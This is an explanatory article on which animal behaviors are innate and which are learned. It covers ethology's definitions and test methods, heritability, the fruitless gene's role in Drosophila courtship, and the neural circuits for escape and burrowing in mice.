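# Which animal behaviors evolution hardwires and which it leaves to learning

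## What "innate" and "learned" mean, and how each is tested

Young animals often flee, feed and court appropriately in situations they have never met before, without lessons, and members of one species do so in much the same way. Animals gain other skills only from what they see, hear and try during their lives. Biologists and psychologists call these two kinds of behavior *innate* and *learned*, and since Darwin's time they have disagreed about where to draw the line between them, or whether one exists. Much of the evidence comes from ethology, the branch of biology that studies behavior as a product of evolution.

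Mallards that grow up with no opportunity to learn courtship tend to develop it anyway (Ariew 1996). In many songbird species, by contrast, an adult male sings the correct song only because he heard grown males sing it when he was young, according to Browne in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*. Both birds need a genome, the full set of an animal's DNA, to grow a brain, ears and a voice, but the songbird must also hear other males sing.

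### The basic terms

A behavior is innate if it develops reliably without the specific experience an animal would need to learn it. Genes do not produce it alone, since nothing develops without food, oxygen and a tolerable temperature. An innate behavior also need not be present at birth. *Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) points out that much sexual and parental behavior appears only in adulthood. And because some learning happens before birth, a behavior that is present at birth is not necessarily innate.

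The textbook case is egg retrieval in the greylag goose, which Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, described in 1938. When an egg rolls from her nest, the goose reaches out, hooks it with her bill and pulls it back in. Every greylag does this in essentially the same way every time. According to teaching material from Macmillan, a goose that has started will continue the motion all the way to the nest even if someone takes the egg away. Lorenz called such a stereotyped, species-typical sequence a *fixed action pattern*. A *sign stimulus* triggers it. This is a simple sensory feature that sets off an innate response, in this case an egg-like object outside the nest.

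A *predisposition* is a looser concept, an unlearned bias to attend to, approach or avoid certain stimuli that learning can build on. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, give the example of fruit flies that, with no previous experience, prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a compound found in citrus. Responding to the smell helps protect the flies against parasitic wasps without their having to recognize a wasp.

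Learning often depends on age. A *sensitive period* is a stretch of early life when a given experience has its strongest lasting effect. Imprinting is the fast early learning by which a chick or gosling becomes attached to whatever it follows. It depends on a sensitive period, innate biases of attention, and what the young bird happens to see.

In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr framed the contrast as one between closed and open programs for behavior carried in the genome, a distinction many biologists still use. A closed program can produce only one or a few outcomes, and changing the surroundings either has no effect or stops development altogether. An open program can produce a range of outcomes, depending on what the animal encounters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) traces the idea to a 1961 paper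 by Mayr. In a passage that circulated on the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), Mayr describes the DNA of the fertilized egg as the program for the individual's "behavior computer" and argues that natural selection favors programs that guarantee behavior which raises fitness.

Closed programs make most sense where an animal has little time to learn or where a mistake would do serious harm. Versace and Vallortigara find unlearned abilities in short-lived species, for which trial and error could be too risky, but also in chickens and humans, so a short life cannot be the whole explanation.

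One act can draw on both kinds of program. The American psychologist Wallace Craig proposed in 1918 that an animal in an "appetitive" state stays agitated until it receives a particular stimulus, then reacts in a rigid, reflex-like way and comes to rest. Experience can improve the animal's search for the stimulus while the stimulus itself and the reaction to it stay fixed. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* shows that Lorenz took his theory of instinct partly from Craig, as did Edward Tolman, whose experiments with rats in mazes came to represent American research on learning. Much of the argument between the two traditions was about whether the search or the reaction deserved attention.

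### How researchers test for each

The oldest test is the deprivation experiment. A researcher rears an animal without a chance to learn a behavior, then presents the stimulus that normally triggers the behavior. To test birdsong, the researcher raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then listens to what it sings the following spring. Early ethologists judged the song innate if it was normal.

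Nobody can deprive an animal of all experience, and Lorenz saw no point in trying. Browne explains that the aim is to withhold only *relevant* experience, meaning anything that could supply the specific information the behavior requires. A bird could learn which notes to sing from another bird's song, but not from light or food.

Even so, a successful performance shows only that the withheld factor was not needed, not whether the factors left in place were. Tinbergen came to accept that the result "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms." Researchers can also withhold only the experiences they think of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a mother rat's licking of her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults, an influence an experimenter might not think to control for. Experience can also start inside the egg, where ducklings hear their own calls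 before hatching.

A failed test is equally hard to interpret. Versace and Vallortigara note that rodents raised in darkness do not develop a normal visual cortex, so an animal that fails a visual test after dark-rearing may have impaired vision rather than a lack of learning. This is one reason they favor precocial species, such as chickens, whose young move about and feed themselves soon after hatching. A researcher can rear a chick in a lit, controlled enclosure and test it within hours or days, before it has seen much.

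Cross-fostering swaps an experience rather than removing it. The researcher moves eggs or newborns to parents of another species or strain. If the young behave like their genetic parents, that suggests the behavior came from something they had before the move, whereas behaving like their foster parents suggests it came from the new home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* illustrates the logic with two imaginary students, one 6′2″ tall and the other 4′2″. Suppose we clone both and raise each clone in the other's environment. Genes account for the difference if the clones reach the heights of their originals, and the environment does if the heights are swapped. If both clones end up at 5′8″, which is closer to what one should expect, both matter.

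The weakness of a swap is that it can't remove the effects of anything that happened before the young were moved. Water fleas grow defensive armor when they detect predators, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reports that their offspring also grow armor, even without detecting a predator themselves. In a fostering experiment begun at birth, researchers would mistake such an effect for a genetic one.

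Researchers can also cross two species or strains that behave differently. The hybrids carry genes from both, and making the cross in both directions, with the mother coming from either strain, helps show whether the mother's body matters apart from her genes. If the hybrids then breed among themselves, their offspring inherit the two sets of genes in new combinations, so researchers can see which stretches of chromosome go with which behavior. But a cross can only explain differences between the strains, not behavior they share. A stretch of DNA that tracks a difference may also affect behavior indirectly, for example through body size, sharper hearing, or a greater readiness to learn.

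Selective breeding can test whether genetic differences contribute to variation in a behavior. Suppose a population of mice averages 20 on some measure of behavior, and a breeder mates only animals that average 30. The selection differential, *S*, is 10. If their offspring, reared in the same conditions as before, average 24, the response to selection, *R*, is 4. Geneticists use the ratio *R*/*S*, here 0.4, to estimate how much of the original variation was due to genetic differences. A clear response over generations shows that the population contained genetic variation affecting the behavior, but not that the behavior is unlearned. Versace and Vallortigara cite experiments in which Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning about smells, and the flies passed on an improved ability to learn.

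Finally, a researcher can alter a single gene and observe the result. This gives the strongest evidence that the gene has an effect, though the effect may appear only in some environments. The earlier Stanford entry gives the hypothetical example of a gene whose enzyme works only below a certain temperature, so animals with and without the gene differ only in the cold. Making a new behavior appear is more informative than abolishing an existing one, because a behavior can be disrupted in many ways. A songbird will never sing properly if a gene it needs for hearing is disabled, but that doesn't show that the gene contained the song.

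### Lehrman's critique and Lorenz's reply

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published an influential critique of Lorenz's theory. He agreed that naive animals perform stereotyped, species-typical acts, but he objected to calling those acts innate. He argued that the label "obscures the necessity of investigating developmental processes", because it sounds like an explanation and can lead researchers to stop there.

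One of Lehrman's examples was pecking in newly hatched chicks, which looks like a clear case of instinct. He cited with approval the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had studied chicks inside the egg and held that the embryo's heartbeat moves its head up and down, and that pecking develops from this movement. Whether or not Kuo was right, he was trying to explain how the behavior develops. Lehrman saw development as a sequence of stages, in each of which the organism interacts with its surroundings and is slightly changed before the next, rather than as a combination of two separate ingredients, heredity and environment.

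He also objected that researchers who found one of the properties Lorenz attributed to instincts tended to assume the rest. A behavior might be universal in a species, for instance, and still depend on experience.

Lorenz answered in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965). He conceded that no behavior as a whole is innate, since every behavior needs an environment to develop in, but he still wanted to explain why behavior fits an animal's surroundings. If pecking is an after-effect of a heartbeat, it is a lucky accident that pecking also gets a chick fed, and Lorenz did not believe such a fit could be accidental. He argued that information about the surroundings must have entered the animal, either through learning within its lifetime or through natural selection over many generations. Following Donald Campbell, he compared natural selection to pure induction, with the results stored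 in the genes.

A person's palms form calluses where the skin rubs, so the calluses reflect that person's own experience. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will press on the ground. Nothing in the chick's life could have produced that pattern, so Lorenz concluded that it came from the species' past.

His favorite behavioral example is less well supported. Male sticklebacks, small fish with red bellies in the breeding season, supposedly attack anything red underneath even if they have never met another male. Mameli and Bateson note that later researchers did not replicate Tinbergen's experiment on this. A case that Browne takes from Mayr may support Lorenz better. In a stream system on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, male sticklebacks turned from red to black about 8,000 years ago under pressure from predators. Given a free choice, females from that population still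 picked a red male over a black one five times out of six. They had no opportunity to learn that red males make good mates, which was not true where they lived.

Lehrman replied in 1970 that Lorenz's two routes were not so easy to tell apart. Some experiences teach an animal something specific and others only keep it healthy, but many fall in between, and Mameli and Bateson agree with him on this. The genetic route has a problem too, because, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has pointed out, genes strictly speaking code only for the order of amino acids in a protein. No one has found a description of a red belly in DNA, and a long chain of causes leads from those proteins to a fish's preference for red.

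Lehrman was more convincing about development, and Lorenz was right that adaptation needs explaining however a behavior develops. Dhein defends instinct concepts by narrowing the scope of Lehrman's objection. A physiologist who wants to know how an adult toad's nervous system fires its tongue at prey can take the circuit as given without losing anything. That is fair, but what a genome can fix is a question about development, so an answer has to explain how the circuit forms.

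### One word, several properties

The confusion over these terms was bad enough in 1955 that the psychologist William Verplanck titled a paper *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* Later writers tried to clear it up by listing what people mean. In 1991 Patrick Bateson, a biologist who worked on imprinting, counted six senses of "innate": present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging through development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 candidate definitions. They rejected those that fit every trait ("genetically influenced"), those that fit none ("genetically determined"), and those that relied on terms as unclear as "innate" itself. The eight they kept include appearing reliably at a given stage of life, being typical of the species, being a product of natural selection,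 and being insensitive to certain changes in the environment.

A trait can have some of these properties without others. Probably every human adult believes that water quenches thirst, and the philosopher Stephen Stich used that belief in 1975 to show that a universal trait can be learned. Mameli and Bateson hold that whether the eight properties tend to occur together is an empirical question, and that researchers have mostly assumed they do and seldom checked. Some philosophers think the properties cluster, at least within psychology. Others would drop the word "innate" altogether.

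Insensitivity to the environment is the most troublesome meaning of "innate", because a behavior can be insensitive to one kind of experience and sensitive to another. A male brown-headed cowbird, a species that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, sings a fair approximation of his species' song even if he has never heard another cowbird. By that test, his song looks far more innate than a song sparrow's, which depends heavily on what other males sing. But courtship with females shapes the cowbird's song much more than it does most sparrows' songs, as the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery pointed out in 2008. So which song counts as more innate depends on which kind of experience is being considered.

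Scientists can confuse these meanings too. When Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave researchers and laypeople the same descriptions of birdsong, the researchers were just as quick as the laypeople to call a song innate because of one property. The study was small, but researchers can easily avoid the confusion by stating which experience an animal went without and what it did anyway. A definition based on "the specific experience needed to learn it" makes them ask which experience that is.

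### Why heritability measures something else

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The earlier Stanford entry calls the common reading of a heritability of 0.4 as "40% innate" a vulgar fallacy.

Take a population of mice that build nests of different weights. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Say that it comes to 100 units, of which 40 go with genetic differences and 60 with differences in surroundings, such as how much bedding each mouse has. In the simplest version of the formula,

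heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance = 40 ÷ (40 + 60) = 0.4.

Now give every mouse the same bedding, so that the environmental part shrinks from 60 to 10. Heritability becomes 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Replace the mice with clones of a single animal and the genetic part vanishes, so heritability is 0. The way in which a mouse comes to build a nest has not changed at any point. (Real calculations need further terms, because genes can have different effects in different surroundings and because animals with certain genes may seek out certain surroundings.)

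A trait that every member of a species shares therefore tends to have a heritability near zero, however innate it is. If all greylag geese roll eggs in the same way, there is almost no variation to divide between genes and environment, and what little remains may come from injury or illness. Human fingers are the standard example. Nearly everyone grows five on each hand despite wide differences in diet and upbringing, and many of the exceptions result from accidents. Discover's *Genetic vs. heritable trait* describes the number of fingers as inherited but not heritable.

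A learned behavior can also be highly heritable. If a group of young songbirds all hear the same recorded tutor, and genetic differences in hearing or memory account for 90% of the variance in how accurately they copy it, the heritability of accuracy is 0.9. Yet every bird learned its song from the recording and would not have sung it otherwise. Similarly, equal access to education raises the heritability of IQ in a community because it removes one source of difference between children, but it doesn't make their abilities more innate.

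Researchers cannot breed humans or swap them between families for an experiment, so they usually estimate human heritability from twins. Identical twins share virtually all of their DNA and fraternal twins about half, so the method doubles the difference between the two groups' correlations. The *Heritability* entry gives an example for height, with a correlation of 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. Of the remaining variance, 0.15 is attributed to the home that twins share and 0.05 to whatever they do not share. The calculation compares people who already have the trait and doesn't show how they acquired it, so a high figure from twin studies of human values would leave open whether people learn those values.

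## Courtship in fruit flies

Researchers can rear a fruit fly without adult company, alter one of its genes, and switch chosen brain cells on and off while it behaves, none of which they can do with human twins. They have used all three methods to study courtship in male *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly, and few complex behaviors have turned out to depend so little on learning.

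### What the male does

A male that detects a female turns toward her and follows. He taps her abdomen with a foreleg, then holds out one wing and vibrates it to produce his species' courtship song. He licks her genitals and tries to copulate, and he succeeds if she allows it. *The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate* lists the steps in this order.

A male fruit fly can court without practice or another male to copy. In *The role of fruitless in specifying courtship behaviors across divergent Drosophila species*, Baker, Guan and colleagues (2024) housed males alone within eight hours of their emergence as adults, and the males still courted when they later met a female. In *fruitless tunes functional flexibility of courtship circuitry during development*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021) also kept males singly and tested them at four to eight days old.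 Normal males courted more than 80% of the time in a ten-minute test with a virgin female. They hardly courted another male, so they could also tell the sexes apart. These flies had shared their food with other larvae when young, but larvae don't court, so the males had no courtship to copy.

The male relies on simple cues in courtship. He follows the female's movement by sight, and he smells and tastes her pheromones, chemicals that members of a species use to signal to one another. Two chemicals that males carry, 7-tricosene and *cis*-vaccenyl acetate (cVA), discourage other males from courting them. *Intense light unleashes male–male courtship behaviour in wild-type Drosophila* reports that males can still court each other under intense light.

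Pan, Robinett and Baker (2011), in *Turning Males On*, gave male flies a heat-sensitive protein that makes selected neurons fire when the fly is warm. When warmed, solitary males went through almost every step of courtship, from song to ejaculation. The instructions for these movements must therefore already be in the male's nervous system, and a real female triggers and steers them.

### How one gene shapes the circuit

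Much of this depends on a gene called *fruitless*. Both sexes have it, but their cells process it differently. When a cell uses a gene, it first makes an RNA copy, then cuts out some pieces and joins the rest, which is called splicing. Female cells contain a protein called Transformer, which changes where they cut the *fruitless* copy. The spliced copy then includes an early stop signal, so females make no working protein from it. Males lack Transformer, so their cells cut at the default place and make a male-specific protein called FruM.

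FruM appears in about 2,000 neurons, roughly 2% of the total. It is a transcription factor, a protein that changes which other genes a cell uses, and through those genes it affects whether a neuron survives, how it branches and what it connects to. It alters more than 60 types of neuron in the central brain, according to 2021 work by Brovkina and colleagues summarized in The Interactive Fly's *GeneBrief*. The protein comes in at least three forms. In *Cellular and Behavioral Functions of fruitless Isoforms in Drosophila Courtship* (2014), von Philipsborn, Jörchel and colleagues removed one form from particular neurons, and the branches of those neurons took on a female shape. Males that lacked this form altogether failed to copulate and left out one component of the song.

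FruM acts mainly while the nervous system is developing. Chen and colleagues suppressed it for two days at one of nine stages of life. Males that lost it around the start of pupation, when a larva begins to turn into an adult, later courted females less than 10% of the time, and none mated. Males that lost it just after emerging as adults courted normally. The suppression outlasted the two days, but that cannot explain why the earlier loss impaired courtship so much more.

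In the best-known experiment on the gene, Ebru Demir and Barry Dickson built versions of *fruitless* that cells splice only in the male way or only in the female way, whatever the fly's sex (*fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, 2005). Males with the female version lost normal courtship. Females with the male version, though otherwise normal, courted other females. They also courted males engineered to produce female pheromones, so they had acquired the male's preference for those pheromones as well as his courtship movements. Demir and Dickson concluded that the splicing of one gene specifies "essentially all aspects of a complex innate behavior."

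That was too strong, because these females court less than males do and do not attempt copulation, although a textbook page, Oxford University Press' *Brain Sex in Drosophila*, credits them with the entire male ritual. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test, the females held out a wing but did not produce a proper song. One reason is that they lack P1 neurons, which males need to start and sustain courtship. A second sex-determining gene, *doublesex*, causes those cells to die in females, and FruM doesn't restore them. Neuroscience News' *How genes control courtship and aggression* reports that Kenichi Ishii and colleagues found that *doublesex* provides the male-specific neurons that carry out courtship, while *fruitless* strengthens courtship toward females.

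Males without any FruM are more surprising. They do not court if they grow up alone, but Yufeng Pan and Bruce Baker found in 2014 that such males can acquire courtship by living in a group. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing. Groups of eight such males showed no courtship chains, in which several males court one another in a line, after three hours together, but formed them readily after one to three days. Reducing FruM without removing it had other effects, as the share of time that males spent courting in the tests shows:

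| Males | With a female | With a male |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | over 80% | about 0% |
| FruM reduced throughout the nervous system | about 5% | over 50% |
| FruM reduced in the brain only | 57% | 16% |
| FruM reduced mainly outside the brain | 86% | 83% |
| No FruM, kept alone | rarely | rarely |

Chen and colleagues infer that *fruitless* tunes a circuit that can work in several ways, rather than simply switching courtship on. Males with the intact gene court females at the first opportunity. In males without it, much the same neurons can still produce courtship, but only after experience with other flies, so a single gene can determine whether the behavior is innate or learned.

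### Moving a behavior from one species to another

Demir and Dickson gave females a behavior that males of their own species already had. In *Cross-species implementation of an innate courtship behavior*, Tanaka, Hara and colleagues (2025) gave *D. melanogaster* males a behavior that their species lacks, taken from *Drosophila subobscura*. Males of that species feed the female during courtship.

*Behavioral Evolution of Drosophila* describes the natural ritual, in which the male taps the female, extends his proboscis (the tubular mouthpart) toward her, and may open and close his wings like scissors and swing his middle legs. Then he moves quickly in front of her, spreads both wings and passes her a drop of regurgitated food, mouth to mouth. She will not accept him without it. The drop is nutritious, and because females of this species seldom mate twice, a male runs little risk of feeding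 another male's offspring, according to *Elevated temperatures have sex-specific effects on nuptial gift behavior*. *D. melanogaster* males do not feed females during courtship. The two species separated about 30 to 35 million years ago.

To find the cells responsible, the team put heat-activated proteins into different groups of FruM neurons in *D. subobscura*, warmed the flies, and compared the brains of those that regurgitated with those that did not. NICT, the Japanese research institute where part of the team works, reports that the cells are 16 to 18 neurons that produce insulin-like hormones. Nagoya University's *プロポーズの流儀を決める遺伝子と脳のスイッチを解明* (2025) gives the number as 18, out of about 140,000 neurons in the brain. Activating them while a male courted made him offer gifts often, and silencing them suppressed the offers. Removing FruM from only these cells kept them from growing their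 long projections, and the males stopped giving gifts.

*D. melanogaster* has the same insulin-producing cells, but they make no FruM and their projections are short. When Tanaka and colleagues forced the cells to make FruM, they grew long projections with working synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and the males began to regurgitate food as they pursued females. The males also kept singing, which JST's *Nagoya University and NICT elucidate the genes and brain neural circuits* (2025) takes as a hint that separate circuits control the song and the food gift.

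The announcements claim somewhat more than the paper's abstract. Nagoya University reports that the altered males held out a gift to the female and that the new projections connected to the neurons that command courtship. In the abstract, Tanaka and colleagues write of "increased regurgitation". Science News' *A single protein makes lovesick flies spill their guts* calls the connection to the courtship neurons only possible. Regurgitating food during a chase is the central part of the *D. subobscura* ritual, but not all of it. The experiment also changed only the males, and *D. melanogaster* females have not evolved to need a gift.

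Still, the researchers changed the activity of one gene in fewer than 20 cells, and the flies did something during courtship that their species does not do, so in that sense the phrase "single gene" is fair. But *fruitless* does not contain a description of gift-giving. The altered males already had a circuit for pursuing females and could already regurgitate. Daisuke Yamamoto, the study's senior author, told Science News that overfed *D. melanogaster* bring up some of their stomach contents, and that the insulin-producing neurons, which reach the gut and mouthparts, are involved. FruM linked the two systems by making the altered cells grow, as it does elsewhere in the male brain.

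An older experiment, recounted by Baker and colleagues, supports this reading. Researchers put *fruitless* genes from species with quite different courtship into *D. melanogaster* males, and the males still courted like *D. melanogaster*. So the differences between these species' rituals probably lie in the genes that FruM acts on and, as the gift shows, in which cells make FruM.

### The same gene with different effects

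If the effect of *fruitless* depends on the rest of the animal, the same change should have different results in a distant relative. Baker and colleagues tested this in *Drosophila virilis*, which split from the lineage of *D. melanogaster* almost 60 million years ago. Both sexes of *D. virilis* sing: the male vibrates one wing, and the female answers by vibrating both.

Deleting the sites where Transformer binds made females splice *fruitless* in the male way. In *D. melanogaster*, a female with just one altered copy courts other females and cannot lay eggs. *D. virilis* females with one altered copy showed very little male courtship and never sang the male song. They mated at about 40% of the normal rate, and almost half of those that mated produced young.

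With two altered copies, *D. virilis* females did court other females, tapping and licking them about as much as males do. Eight of the 24 sang the male's one-wing song, and the wild-type females answered them as they would a male. But the altered females sang it almost ten times less than males do. They also still sang the female two-wing song, and with a male they sang far more of it than normal females do. They never mated during the 25-minute tests, and between duets they sparred with the males courting them. The difference between the species may be smaller than it looks, because Baker and colleagues did not measure how much FruM the altered females made, and a single copy may have yielded less of it in *D. virilis*.

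In the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, the *fruitless* gene affects hearing. Males find females by the sound of their flight, and *fruitless is essential for male Aedes aegypti mosquito attraction* (Kamikouchi, 2026) reports that males without FruM lose all attraction to this sound. The electrical signals from their ears are about one-sixth as strong as normal. *Fruitless mutant male mosquitoes gain attraction to human odor* reports that such males also become attracted to the smell of humans, although only females of this species bite.

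### What a male learns from rejection

Fruit flies learn well enough that researchers have bred better learners from them, and even courtship has a learned part. A female that has recently mated usually refuses other males. A male that spends time courting such a female without success courts less afterward, even when his next partner is a receptive virgin. Researchers call this courtship conditioning. They measure it by comparing trained males with naive ones, which have not had the experience:

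learning index = (naive courtship − trained courtship) ÷ naive courtship.

If naive males court for 80% of a test and trained males for 40%, the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means rejection made no difference.

Male fruit flies learn with the help of cues they already respond to. The Interactive Fly describes an experiment in which pure 9-pentacosene, a female pheromone, was added to the test chamber. The chemical made males more likely to attempt copulation, which is its unlearned effect. It also changed the learning index by an amount that depended on the dose, and the experimenters concluded that it is part of what males learn to associate with failed courtship. Males transfer their own pheromone, cVA, to females during mating, so a mated female carries the scent of a previous partner. *Generalization of courtship learning in Drosophila is mediated by cis-vaccenyl acetate*, a paper listed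 in The Interactive Fly, reports that cVA leads males to apply what they learned with one female to others.

Company in adulthood also changes how sensitive some of a male's smell neurons are, according to evidence cited by Chen and colleagues, and *Sexual Experience Enhances Drosophila melanogaster Male Mating Behavior and Success* reports that males do better at mating if they have mated before. In all these cases experience changes how readily or successfully a male courts, but he does not have to learn the song, the order of the steps, or the attraction to a moving, female-scented fly.

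A plausible reason for this division is that a female's scent and the song she responds to stay much the same from one generation to the next, so natural selection has had time to build in the right responses. But the number of nearby females that have already mated can change within a day, and a male can only find that out by courting them.

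## Escape and burrowing in mice

A mouse that misjudges a hawk may die before it can learn from the mistake. Mice flee from a hawk-like shadow the first time they see one, and neuroscientists have traced much of the circuit involved. Related species of wild mice differ in how readily they flee and in the burrows they dig, so researchers can compare them to look for what evolution changed.

### The looming response

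In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put laboratory mice one at a time into a box with a computer monitor for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner. After ten minutes of plain gray, a black disk appeared directly over the mouse. It grew in 250 milliseconds from 2 degrees of the visual field, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, to 20 degrees, about the span of a hand. This repeated 15 times with short pauses. Most of the ten mice ran to the shelter and the others froze. Three started to run before the disk had first reached its full size.

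The disk has to be dark, overhead and growing at about the right speed. Mice did not flee within a second from a white disk that grew, a white disk that shrank, or a disk that darkened without growing. A black disk growing on a screen under the floor had no effect either. Some mice fled within a second when the disk grew at 35 degrees per second, but none did at a tenth or ten times that speed. A dark shape with these features is therefore a sign stimulus for escape. It is also a *proxy cue*, a simple signal that an innate circuit can detect and that normally accompanies the thing that matters, in this case a bird of prey.

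Why some mice flee and others freeze is less clear. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, showed a similar disk to 58 male mice that had never seen one. Forty-four ran and then froze, and 14 froze at once. Each mouse tended to respond the same way when tested again. Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during their study. The mice at Harvard had fled every time and never frozen, and the two researchers suspect that housing conditions made the difference.

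### From the eye to the midbrain

A mouse's retina contains about 20 kinds of circuit, each responding to a different feature of the scene. Yilmaz and Meister's results point to cells that respond when part of the scene gets darker. One of their candidates, the W3 cell, is most common in the lower retina, which receives light from above. Movement of the whole scene suppresses W3 cells, and a moving background also made the mice less likely to flee.

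The candidate cells send their signals to the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain with a map of the visual field. Its surface layers receive input from the eye and pass signals to deeper layers. From there the signals reach the dorsal periaqueductal gray (dPAG), a region deeper in the midbrain whose excitatory neurons start the mouse running. Shang and colleagues stimulated two other pathways out of the colliculus. Mice ran and then froze when the pathway led to the parabigeminal nucleus, but only froze when it led to part of the thalamus.

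None of this requires the cerebral cortex. When Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, silenced several visual areas of the cortex in untrained mice, the mice fled from the disk as usual. Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, note that a response within 250 milliseconds leaves little time for central processing. Fear of heights may work similarly, since *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that it does not depend on the primary visual cortex in naive mice.

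A short path from the eye helps explain how the escape response can exist before any learning. All mice grow the same types of retinal cell, and fibers from a given part of the retina reach the same part of the colliculus. Activity in a given cell type at a given place therefore signals much the same event in every mouse, and natural selection can favor a connection from there to the neurons that start an escape. By contrast, a pattern of cortical activity representing hawks would form only after a mouse had seen some, and it might involve different cells in each mouse.

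The circuit still needs time and light to mature. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022), Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura found that 11 of 12 mice did not flee from the disk at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes opened. Mice fled in 18% of trials at three weeks and 66% at four weeks. Mice kept in darkness during that fourth week fled in only 22% of trials and froze in 30%, while mice kept in identical boxes with normal lighting fled in 54% and froze in 8%.

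A mouse's response to a looming disk still counts as innate under the definition used here, because ordinary light contains no information about hawks. But even if the mouse has never seen a looming disk before, what else it has seen can affect whether it runs or freezes.

### Two species with different thresholds

Deer mice, the genus *Peromyscus*, live across North America. The prairie deer mouse (*P. maniculatus bairdii*) lives in dense vegetation, while its sister species, the oldfield mouse (*P. polionotus*), lives in open fields with little cover. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed both species the same disk. All the mice came from laboratory colonies, so they had no experience of hawks.

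The researchers varied how threatening the disk was by changing its contrast with the gray background:

contrast = (background brightness − disk brightness) ÷ background brightness.

A black disk has a contrast of 100%, and a disk 28% as bright as the background has a contrast of 72%. The table shows how many mice escaped. Baier and colleagues defined escape as running faster than about 56 centimeters per second.

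| Stimulus | Prairie mice that escaped | Oldfield mice that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Disk at 32% contrast, five times | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| Disk at 72% contrast, five times | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| Disk at 100% contrast, five times | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |
| Black disk once, with a shelter | 21 of 28 | 6 of 26 |
| Black disk once, no shelter | 17 of 23 | 1 of 20 |
| Rising ultrasound, five times | 12 of 24 | 1 of 19 |

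Both species mostly froze at the lowest contrast and mostly fled at the highest, but Baier and colleagues estimate that prairie mice begin to flee at about half the threat intensity that oldfield mice require. Even with a fully black disk, 73% of the oldfield mice that eventually ran had frozen first. A third species, the white-footed mouse (*P. leucopus*), flees as readily as the prairie mouse, so the threshold for fleeing probably changed in the oldfield mouse's lineage.

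The test with sound counts against the explanation that oldfield mice don't see the disk as well, because the species differed in the same way when there was nothing to see. Neurons in the surface layers of the colliculus also responded to contrast similarly in both species, but this evidence is weaker because Baier and colleagues measured contrast responses in only one mouse of each species.

The researchers then looked further along the pathway by counting cells that contained FOS, a protein neurons make after strong activity, after mice had seen the disk 125 times. Once they accounted for escape speed, the two species did not differ in the number of these cells in the deep colliculus. In the dPAG, prairie mice had about one and a half times as many as oldfield mice, even when the two ran equally fast.

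Recordings from single neurons in mice running on a floating ball showed that activity in the prairie mouse's dorsal periaqueductal gray (dPAG) followed its running speed, even with no disk in view. In oldfield mice, the dPAG responded to the sight of the disk, but its activity was only weakly related to running.

Baier and colleagues also used light to activate neurons in the dPAG, which tended to make prairie mice speed up and oldfield mice slow down. When they used a drug to inhibit the same region, prairie mice fled later, and their escapes became statistically indistinguishable from those of oldfield mice. Inhibition had little effect on freezing. Mice of both species could still flee eventually, so another neural pathway must be able to produce an escape.

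Suppressing the dPAG made prairie mice behave more like oldfield mice, but it did not make oldfield mice behave like prairie mice. *Dash or Freeze*, a Harvard OEB news story, incorrectly reports that the two species "swapped their typical responses."

The experiments are good evidence that evolution changed a threshold inside the brain and left the senses largely unchanged, but they do not identify the genes or the exact cells involved. Neurons in the dPAG were about equally excitable in both species when tested on their own, so Baier and colleagues suspect that other neurons inhibit them more strongly in oldfield mice. There may also be differences downstream. It is plausible, but still a guess, that freezing helps because a running mouse is easy to spot on bare ground.

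Each species' threshold also changes with the light. Reinhard, Vastenavondt and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, tested prairie, oldfield and laboratory mice at light levels like those of a cloudy day and a moonlit night. All three ran sooner and faster from a black disk in the dim light. These were laboratory animals with no experience of predators, so the adjustment for darkness seems to be inherited too.

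### What crosses show about burrows

Prairie and oldfield mice can interbreed, which lets researchers study how many genetic changes separate their behaviors. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) studied this question for burrowing in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*. An oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. Prairie mice dig a short, simple burrow without an escape tunnel.

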